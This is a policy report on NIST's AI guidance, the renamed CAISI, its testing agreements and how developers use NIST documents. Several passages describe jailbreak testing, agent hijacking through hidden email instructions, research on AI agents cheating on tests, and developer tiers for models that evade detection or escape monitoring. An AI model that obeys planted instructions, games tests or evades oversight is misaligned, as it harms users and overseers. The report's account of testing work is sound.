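Suppose that, on average, one attempt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A red team that makes 500 independent attempts has about a 61% chance of never succeeding, and could honestly report that the safeguards held. If users make 10,000 attempts after release, they will succeed ten times on average. To have a 95% chance of finding the weakness, the red team would need to make about 3,000 attempts.

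A standard could require 3,000 attempts, but that would be too few to reliably find rarer weaknesses. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort, because real attempts are not independent. Skilled testers learn from their failures, so a thousand attempts by experts may reveal more than a million by a simple program. A person who finds a reliable method can also share it with thousands of others.

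A red team's results also depend on its access to the model. A tester who can only send requests to a commercial model faces all of its developer's safeguards, while someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove some of them. The institute recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, finding the lowest at which the red team succeeds, and giving the team at least as much information as an attacker would have.

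Another difficulty is elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers can improve performance with clearer instructions, extra software or further training. If they do this badly, a dangerous model may look harmless. The institute tells developers to maximise performance during capability tests and, when interpreting the results, to allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did.

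Testers also cannot carry out the most serious crimes to see whether a model helps. They have to use safer tasks that need similar skills, and experts may disagree about how closely those tasks resemble the crimes. The results may therefore overstate or understate how much the model would help a criminal.

A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence if the test is much easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer basic biology questions, even after serious attempts to improve its performance, is unlikely to guide someone through advanced laboratory work. The institute therefore recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk. This saves money on weak models, but the best models pass the easy tests and still need the expensive ones.

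The most direct of these is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. For instance, researchers can ask beginners to carry out a safe laboratory procedure with the model's help. Such studies are slow and need specialists, whom many developers do not have.

The institute standardised some of the information that developers record about red-teaming, but not the tests themselves. It recommends that developers describe each team's goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access, and summarise how far the exercise succeeded. Readers could then compare how long different teams had worked, for example, but could not tell which model was safer. The institute also recommends red-teaming again when a developer adds safeguards in response to a risk.

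### The draft's status and the reporting duty

Some secondary sources state that NIST finalised the guidelines in mid-2025, but without a final text from NIST, this is unproven and probably wrong. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, updated on 8 January 2026, and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, both call the document "Draft AI 800-1". NIST may have failed to correct an old reference, but that is less likely on two separate pages.

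NIST kept accepting comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, almost eight weeks after the order was revoked. Commenters included the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

Trump revoked the order while NIST still had only a draft of its guidance, so the requirement to submit red-team results based on that guidance probably never took effect.

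A final version of the guidelines would have helped the government less than the order's wording suggests, because companies could still have chosen their own tests. But if the Commerce Department had required the records described in the draft, officials could at least have seen how hard each company had tried to break its own safeguards.

NIST still plans to use the draft in its "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. One planned overlay is for AI developers. NIST said on the January 2026 page that matching its controls to the draft's practices would depend on resources.

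### Test software, attack terms and benchmark guidance

In slides for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) still listed Dioptra, the test software it released in July 2024, among its AI security work. Dioptra makes tests easier to run, but the developer has to decide which attacks to try and what result is good enough.

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It released one edition in January 2024 and finalised another in 2025, with an updated section on generative AI and a new index of attacks and defences. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give later standards and guides a common language. Without one, two red teams might use the same word for different attacks, and nobody could reliably compare their reports.

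On 30 January 2026, the institute released a draft of its next evaluation guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The advice draws partly on the institute's experience of testing models with their developers.

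Benchmarks are easier to standardise than red-teaming because every model can get the same questions under the same conditions. But if the questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well by repeating answers it has already seen. NIST later launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

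Another problem is that a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions people might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) examined how to estimate a model's accuracy on similar questions outside the benchmark. It tested a method in a simulation and on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The method accounted for differences in question difficulty and measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. That makes scores easier to interpret, but it can't show whether a benchmark covers the right dangers.

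The institute acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation, and it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published best practices for evaluations in July 2026, two years after the deadline for NIST's red-teaming guidelines. The network excluded red-teaming, even tests that evaluators can automate, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests.

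## NIST's AI work after the order was revoked, January 2025 to May 2026

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, he cancelled its instructions to NIST but not the documents NIST had already written. The main ones were still on NIST's website in 2026. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. By May 2026 the renamed organization had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, relying on voluntary agreements with developers. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to revise the AI RMF, and NIST was still working on the revision more than a year later.

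### What revocation changed

Trump revoked Biden's order along with a long list of others. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. It required three White House advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The heads of the agencies responsible then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.

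Trump named two documents for revision, both OMB memos on federal agencies' own AI, and no NIST documents. The phrase "other actions" was broad enough to cover NIST's guidance, but it is hard to argue that voluntary guidelines are an obstacle to AI dominance.

NIST's main documents remained available after the order was revoked. The GenAI Profile and SP 800-218A were still on its website in April 2026, and the misuse-risk guidelines remained a draft. The AI RMF also remained online, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

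NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so they do not need an executive order behind them. Biden's order told NIST what to write and by when, but NIST's authority to publish guidance comes from Congress. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, last updated in March 2026, marks the order as rescinded and lists two laws that still apply, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In the 2022 act, Congress directed NIST to support guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI and to establish testbeds. Trump had also told NIST in 2019 to plan the government's part in developing AI standards. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, by contrast, depended on Biden's instruction to use the Defense Production Act.

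Guidance is easy to change. NIST can edit or withdraw it without the formal procedure that an agency must follow to repeal a regulation, so a president who dislikes a passage can tell NIST to remove it. Congress could also change the underlying law. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing partly to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

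### The institute's new name and mission

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. His description of its future role at a reception that evening was more accurate. According to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he called it "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards".

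The department gave the renamed institute six tasks:

- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign AI
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden "backdoors"
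- coordinate testing methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology

Much of this continued what the institute was already doing. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, had described a body that would test models by agreement and write guidance. The institute stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee in June of that year. The new elements were mostly about competition with China and resistance to foreign regulation.

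Lutnick's department also told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST had similarly left speculative risks out of the GenAI Profile in 2024. Loss of human control is not among the department's examples, although the list is not exhaustive. The institute still did some related work, and by March 2026 it had published research on how AI agents try to cheat on tests to get higher scores, which matters to anyone who relies on such tests to show that a model is safe.

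### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the AI Action Plan required by Executive Order 14179. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 actions that named NIST directly. The table shows some of these, using the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

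| Task for NIST | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove certain topics from the AI RMF | Revision in progress |
| Test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Build and update tests for national security risks | More than 40 evaluations of models and a task force with other agencies |
| Publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate their own AI | Draft guidance on benchmarks, and reports on statistical methods and monitoring after release |
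| Help create standards for high-security AI data centres | A plan for a workshop, a study of gaps and a baseline standard |
| Consider a formal guideline and benchmark for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence | A working group, with a first set of test materials due in September |
| Help include AI in standards for responding to cyber incidents | A workshop on 14 May |
| Bring together the AI consortium to work on measurement | New name and membership terms |

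The incident workshop drew more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published that November, listed possible next steps, including an update to NIST's general guide on cyber incidents and new resources for model developers. The GenAI Profile had identified the lack of formal channels for reporting AI incidents as early as July 2024, nearly two years before the workshop collected views on the subject.

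Biden's order gave NIST deadlines, but the White House set none for the plan's AI RMF revision or data centre standards. NIST could therefore take longer over drafts and publish more than one, but nothing required it to finish.

The plan also provided no money, since only Congress can appropriate it. NIST ended its March slides by asking the advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, so hiring remained a problem two years after NIST received special powers to speed it up. In May 2026, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* described Chris Fall as the institute's newly appointed director.

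### The unfinished revision of the AI RMF

The White House told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the AI RMF. *Trump's Plan for AI*, published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does recommend that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, and it includes the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm.

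NIST had not finished revising the framework by the end of May 2026. Its March 2026 slides listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead", and in August its website still had the notice that NIST was updating version 1.0. By then the revision had taken 13 months, compared with 18 for writing the original. That is a long time to spend deleting a few passages, so NIST may have been considering broader changes. Meanwhile it kept building on version 1.0, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile that would guide operators of critical infrastructure towards specific practices for managing AI risks.

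Some of the framework's strongest defenders were businesses. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure and functions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They called it a "common language" that works across jurisdictions, and noted that companies had invested heavily in implementing it. This shows that many companies found the AI RMF useful, but not that it made their AI systems safer. Companies may value a framework partly because it is flexible and has few firm requirements.

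The associations had a practical reason to worry about the framework's structure. Companies organise their records around its numbered subcategories, and the GenAI Profile uses the same numbers. If NIST deleted a subcategory and renumbered the rest, many references in those records and in the profile would point to the wrong subcategory. NIST could avoid this by changing only the wording.

The request does not mention the GenAI Profile but could have a much larger effect on it. About a third of the profile's actions concern false or misleading content, and NIST might have to rewrite or remove them if it applied the same rule to the profile. NIST would have less freedom to change its guidance on bias, because Congress still directs it to support guidelines for testing whether training data and AI applications are biased.

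### Testing by agreement

The institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, a month after NIST published its main documents under the order. According to MeriTalk, the institute renegotiated both agreements under the Trump administration to reflect its priorities. On 5 May 2026, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's March 2026 slides describe the main terms of its memorandums of understanding with AI developers:

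- **Access:** the institute gets privileged access to models before and after release.
- **Confidentiality:** the institute and the developer share test results in confidence, to improve the model's safeguards and the tests themselves.
- **Permission to attack:** the developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to "jailbreak" the model, which means getting past its safeguards, and look for security flaws.

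Developers' terms often forbid this kind of testing, so a researcher without the waiver who tries to make a commercial model explain how to build a weapon may lose access to the model.

Developers frequently provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. If a model with its normal safeguards refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone might be able to do with the model after stealing its weights or finding a reliable jailbreak.

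The institute also chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Staff from these agencies may take part in tests.

Lutnick's 2025 statement mentioned only unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements also support testing in classified settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the institute would test the models in classified settings. NIST's announcement is less definite, and some tests probably don't require classified information.

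The institute has research agreements with outside groups, including RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The agreements give it private benchmarks, which are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in March 2026 the institute also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

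### What the agreements do and do not give the government

The agreements replaced some of what the government lost when Trump revoked the order. One important advantage they have over the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule is that government experts can test models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. But they cover only companies that choose to sign.

| | Proposed reporting rule, 2024 | Testing agreements, May 2026 |
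|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All above the computing thresholds | Those that sign |
| Evidence | The company's answers and its own test results | Tests by government experts |
| Notice of large training runs | Up to six months ahead | Not among the terms NIST has described |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| What the public learns | Normally nothing | Little, because the parties share results in confidence |

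If the institute finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it can tell the developer, explain how the tests worked and warn other agencies. The developer will probably want to fix the problem, since a disaster would ruin its reputation and might lead to strict regulation. But if a competitor is about to release a similar model, the developer may decide that its existing safeguards are good enough, and the institute cannot overrule that decision under the terms NIST has described.

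NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations, including tests of unreleased advanced models, shows that the institute did substantial work. The figure does not show how many different models NIST tested, how long it had with each, or how many tests came early enough to affect a release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no example of a developer changing or delaying a model because of a test.

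Those questions are hard for outsiders to answer because the details are confidential. There are good reasons for that secrecy, as with the proposed reporting rule, but the institute could publish how many models it tests before release and how often developers act on its findings without revealing how to attack the models.

### Testing and standards for AI agents

An AI agent that can read and send email may come across a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files to an attacker. This kind of attack, called agent hijacking, is mostly not a problem for ordinary chatbots. To test whether attackers could hijack agents, the institute built a copy of a typical office system and filled it with thousands of realistic files and messages written by language models. It published its first results in January 2025 and released its improved test software for others to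 use.

It later built an automated red-teaming system that searches for attacks, keeps the most effective ones and develops variations on them. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model, which is more informative than a pass or fail because a model that resists ten standard attacks may fail against an eleventh. NIST warned in its slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. The measure still depends on how good the system is at finding attacks, so a skilled person might break a model more easily.

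In February 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another. No consensus standard for agents existed at the time, according to slides by Schlenoff, a standards official at IEEE's robotics society. NIST also asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security and received about 400 submissions. In March it planned to work next on guidelines for agent security and separate guidelines for preventing distillation attacks.

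### Zero drafts and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up consensus standards without bypassing the bodies that make them. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested, and writes a full draft. It then works with others to submit the draft to a standards body, whose members can revise it and decide whether to adopt it. Jason Matusow, one of NIST's advisers, had suggested something similar in 2024.

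The method could help small organisations that cannot commit to years of standards meetings, and it gives a committee a text to start from. But it can't shorten the arguments if members disagree. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines on two subjects, testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets, but no full draft on either.

The Cyber AI Profile is an ordinary NIST guideline that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and gave the public 45 days to comment. It planned to release another public draft, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. This would let commenters review a second draft, which they could not do in 2024.

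For each subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft gives AI-specific advice and a suggested priority from 1 to 3 for each of the three areas. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes these priorities as high, moderate and "foundational". The last label is confusing because NIST's April 2024 draft of the GenAI Profile used the same word for the minimum actions everyone should take. Even so, the rankings help a company with limited money decide what to do first, which the final GenAI Profile does not do.

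The profile is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in an article on Mondaq that regulators, federal agencies and people suing companies might use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. A draft is a weak basis for that judgement because NIST can still change it.

### The consortium's new name

In late May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The group would now focus on measurement, innovation and AI adoption, and promote American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the changes.

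Six task groups replaced the five working groups of 2024. One is helping with the zero draft on testing, and another works on AI documentation. The other four deal with evaluation methods, chemical and biological security, labelling data about AI risks, and bias and other limitations of generative AI. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, although the groups on evaluation could still cover them.

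FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Without those records, it is difficult to judge whether the companies in the consortium had too much influence over NIST's guidance. NIST also planned to admit qualified applicants in the order they applied, which is simple and treats each applicant equally but does nothing to balance developers with customers, independent researchers and groups that represent the public.

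## How AI developers and other companies used the documents

In a survey of about 500 organisations in the winter of 2025–26, a third said that the AI RMF had influenced how they manage AI. Some of the companies that build the most capable models refer to NIST very little. OpenAI names the AI RMF once in its 2026 safety framework, and Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND. Several of their practices resemble NIST's advice, but developers began publishing policies of this kind before NIST wrote most of that advice. When the companies describe how they test and release models, they do not attribute any change in practice to NIST, and the outside checks they describe use other criteria.

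### Four kinds of use

A company that claims to use a NIST document may be doing any of the following:

- citing the document, for instance as an influence on its policies
- mapping its policies to the document, by listing which of them correspond to which of NIST's entries
- changing a practice because of the document
- having someone outside the company check it against the document

Companies can put very different amounts of effort into using the AI RMF. A bank could cite it in an afternoon, or spend a few weeks mapping its existing chatbot rules to the framework's subcategories without changing the rules. Neither makes the chatbots safer unless the bank finds a gap and fills it. A change in practice is the hardest use to prove, because the bank might have made it anyway without NIST. An outside check would at least show customers whether the bank's claim was true, but NIST does not offer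 one.

### References to NIST in developers' safety frameworks

Since September 2023, AI developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

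Three of the twelve show how differently developers treat NIST. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the clearest reference, describing the company's approach as "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the AI RMF. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) rely mostly on Google's own rules and on work by other developers and research groups. Anthropic announced a compliance framework shortly before a California law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026.

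| Document | AI RMF | GenAI Profile, SP 800-218A or AI 800-1 | Other frameworks it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | Named once, as an influence | Not named | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO security standards, METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework, April 2026 | Not named in the rules on testing, safeguards and release | Not named in those rules | RAND's security levels, Google's Secure AI Framework |
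| Google, progress report, February 2026 | Not named in the account of governance and testing | Not named in that account | Google's own safety and security frameworks |
| Anthropic, announcement of its compliance framework, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Its own Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic's announcement is a short summary, so its omission of NIST means less than the same omission in a full framework would. The findings for these three companies also may not apply to the other nine. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, sell software to many businesses and government agencies, so they may have more reason to cite NIST.

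OpenAI had a legal reason to mention standards. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with that law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its one sentence about NIST may therefore reflect the California requirement more than NIST's own influence. An article in the National Law Review advised companies to align such frameworks with established standards, such as the GenAI Profile and ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI named ISO/IEC 42001 but not the GenAI Profile.

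The rest of OpenAI's framework follows European and Californian law more closely than it follows NIST's four functions. It addresses "systemic" risks, a term from the EU's AI Act that OpenAI also uses for catastrophic risks under the California law. It covers risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. NIST's documents contain no comparable figure.

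Google DeepMind uses graded security levels, which NIST left out of SP 800-218A. It recommends a level slightly above RAND's level 2 for models that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind may itself accept weaker security for a model if, for example, the protection matches what other companies give to similar models. It adopted RAND's goals but not the specific measures in RAND's report, so an outsider would still have to ask which measures it uses to meet level 3.

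### Practices that resemble NIST's advice

It is easy to match parts of OpenAI's framework to NIST's documents, although OpenAI does not do so itself.

| NIST's advice | Similar practice at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Set minimum thresholds and review them before releasing a model (GenAI Profile) | Defines three tiers of capability for some risks, and decides in advance which test results suggest that a model has reached a new tier |
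| Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerance (AI RMF) | Records why the risks from a model are acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold |
| Protect model weights, for instance with encryption or by requiring several people to authorise an action (SP 800-218A) | Encrypts unreleased weights, and uses controls such as approval by several people and detailed logs |
| Allow for attackers who put more effort into a model than its testers did (AI 800-1) | Treats the result of a single round of testing as the least the model can do, not the most |

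With a table like this, OpenAI could reasonably tell a customer that it follows much of NIST's guidance. But the table doesn't show that NIST influenced OpenAI, because encryption and access logs are ordinary security measures that companies used long before SP 800-218A.

The companies' practices differ from the GenAI Profile on loss of control, which NIST largely left out. OpenAI has three tiers for this risk and calls most of them exploratory. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and a model in the third can hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out that it is escaping human control. Google DeepMind assesses whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both loss of control and sabotage by AI systems. The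 profile has no such tests, so the companies could not have taken these practices from it.

Better evidence of NIST's influence would be a dated change that a company explained by citing NIST. For example, a developer might start retesting its models after each round of fine-tuning and cite the GenAI Profile's advice to do so. OpenAI has promised to publish important changes to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons, and to review the framework at least once a year, considering factors such as new standards. Its future change logs could show whether NIST's guidance affected its practices. The framework's current text does not mention any such change.

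General trends also give little sign that developers became more open after NIST published its guidance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. This transparency index covers what companies disclose about matters such as training data and the effects of their models after release. Nearly all leading developers published results from tests of their models' abilities, but few published results from tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. The GenAI Profile recommends reporting to people outside the company, and these figures suggest that many developers did not treat such advice as a priority. They do not show what companies did in private, including any safety tests they ran without publishing the results.

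### Influence from company practice on NIST's drafts

The companies may also have influenced NIST. The first safety frameworks came out a month before Biden signed the order in October 2023. NIST requested public input that December, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the first versions of their frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, according to METR. The AI Safety Institute released its first draft of AI 800-1, the guidelines on misuse risk, two months later.

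The AI 800-1 draft follows much the same steps as the companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind describes the companies' shared approach as identifying the abilities that would make a model dangerous, testing for them, and preparing safeguards for when a model acquires them. The second draft moved from risk thresholds to matching safeguards with capabilities, which brought the guidelines even closer to the way companies already worked.

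The order of events makes it plausible that the institute borrowed from the companies, but does not prove it. Both may have drawn on the same earlier ideas, such as METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI acknowledges as a source. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) concluded that government proposals such as the GenAI Profile and the EU's code built indirectly on both company frameworks and risk management standards, and that this relationship was often left implicit. NIST could have made it clear by stating which recommendations came from existing company practice and which were new.

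Guidance borrowed from companies is clearly feasible, since some developers already follow it, and it may encourage slower companies to catch up. But if NIST only wrote down what the leading developers were doing, the guidance could not have made those developers any safer, and their models pose the greatest risks.

### Surveys of other companies

The best available figures on other companies come from a survey of business leaders that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the sample as about 500 organisations from many industries and regions, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, none of whom were from China, reported which laws, orders and standards influenced their organisations' decisions on responsible AI, a broad term for practices meant to make AI safe, fair and reliable. They could name more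 than one.

| Influence | Previous survey | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not an option | 36% |
| NIST's AI RMF | Not an option | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 17% | 12% |

A third is a large share for a voluntary American document in an international survey. The binding AI Act influenced only ten percentage points more of the organisations. But "influenced" could refer to any of the four kinds of use, so a manager who had only borrowed some definitions from the AI RMF could give the same answer as one who had rebuilt the company's testing programme around it.

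The sample probably makes the framework look more popular than it is. McKinsey surveyed people directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Organisations without such people are less likely to use the AI RMF and less likely to appear in the survey. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on managing AI, but it has no obvious reason to favour NIST's framework over another.

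The survey cannot show whether use of the AI RMF is growing, because the framework was not an answer option the year before. Its addition may also explain part of the fall in "none of these", since a company that had used only the AI RMF could now select it. ISO/IEC 42001 leads the AI RMF by only three percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

Slightly more organisations named an executive order as an influence than the year before, even though Trump had revoked Biden's order about eleven months before the survey began. The option did not specify which president's order it meant. Some respondents may have been thinking of Trump's orders on AI, while others may have kept policies they had written in response to Biden's. The 21% therefore does not measure how many companies still followed the 2023 order.

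The survey provides some evidence that companies changed how they manage AI, but not that NIST was the reason. The share of companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. The average score for how developed their practices are rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on McKinsey's four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. North America had the smallest improvement, from 2.1 to 2.2. If the AI RMF were the main cause, one would expect a larger improvement there, since the framework is probably best known in the United States.

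McKinsey also found that organisations with clear responsibility for responsible AI, especially in a dedicated AI governance role or an internal audit and ethics team, scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly responsible. This fits the AI RMF's advice to assign responsibility for AI risk, but the comparison is partly circular because governance is one of the five things McKinsey's score measures. A company with clear responsibilities would score higher even if its AI systems were no safer.

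The figures on harm are less encouraging. About 25% of organisations said their policies had reduced AI incidents, up from 17%. But the share reporting incidents stayed at 8%, and fewer of the affected organisations rated their response as excellent. Companies were also using AI more widely, so safety might have improved somewhat even though the share with incidents did not fall. The sample included only about 40 affected organisations, so small changes in these numbers mean little.

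NIST's framework has had a more visible effect on vocabulary. Stanford's report divides responsible AI into 14 dimensions, such as privacy, security and robustness, and cites the AI RMF as a reference for ten of them. Researchers and companies can use NIST's definitions without adopting the rest of the framework. But in February 2026, nine business associations asked for the framework's structure to be kept, which is evidence that many companies had at least mapped their policies to it. Renumbering the framework's entries would not matter to a company that only cited it.

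### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. An independent auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, but there is no equivalent certification for the AI RMF.

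Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had issued it an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks from its AI. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists the certificate among the steps it takes to meet promises made to governments at international summits. Customers can therefore rely on an auditor's assessment for part of what Anthropic says about how it manages AI.

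Anthropic's certificate covers its management system, not the safety of any particular model. An auditor can check that the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but does not have to establish whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two companies could hold the same certificate while accepting very different levels of risk. Companies that follow the AI RMF can differ in the same way, which is its main weakness.

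OpenAI, by contrast, names ISO/IEC 42001 only as an influence, alongside the AI RMF. It does list outside audits of its information security, including certification under the older standard ISO 27001. Those audits cover some of the same practices as SP 800-218A, such as controlling access to sensitive data. They show that OpenAI is willing to let outsiders check it against a standard, though it did not choose NIST's guidance for that purpose.

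Companies that want to use both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 can rely on a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one document to entries in the other. If a customer asks a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 whether it follows the AI RMF, the company could look up the AI RMF's subcategory on executives' responsibility for AI risk, find the matching ISO requirement on leadership, and show the customer the records it prepared for its auditor. It would need new records only for subcategories that had no match.

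Using a crosswalk saves work, but a match shows only that two entries cover the same subject. One may be stricter or more specific than the other, so an ISO certificate and a crosswalk together do not amount to a certificate for the AI RMF. A company could also complete the mapping without changing its practices.

The choice between the two documents depends partly on whom a company needs to convince. A certificate is useful to a supplier whose customers want independent proof. The AI RMF suits a company that mainly wants to organise its own work, since the company can adopt the framework in part and needs no auditor. The business associations also valued the framework for working across jurisdictions.

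### Outside checks on developers

Google says that independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, tested Gemini 3 and that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to it. Google presents this testing as confirmation that its models meet the safety practices in its own framework. Its internal red team also completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. These checks resemble what NIST recommends, but Google wrote the framework it measures itself against and can change it.

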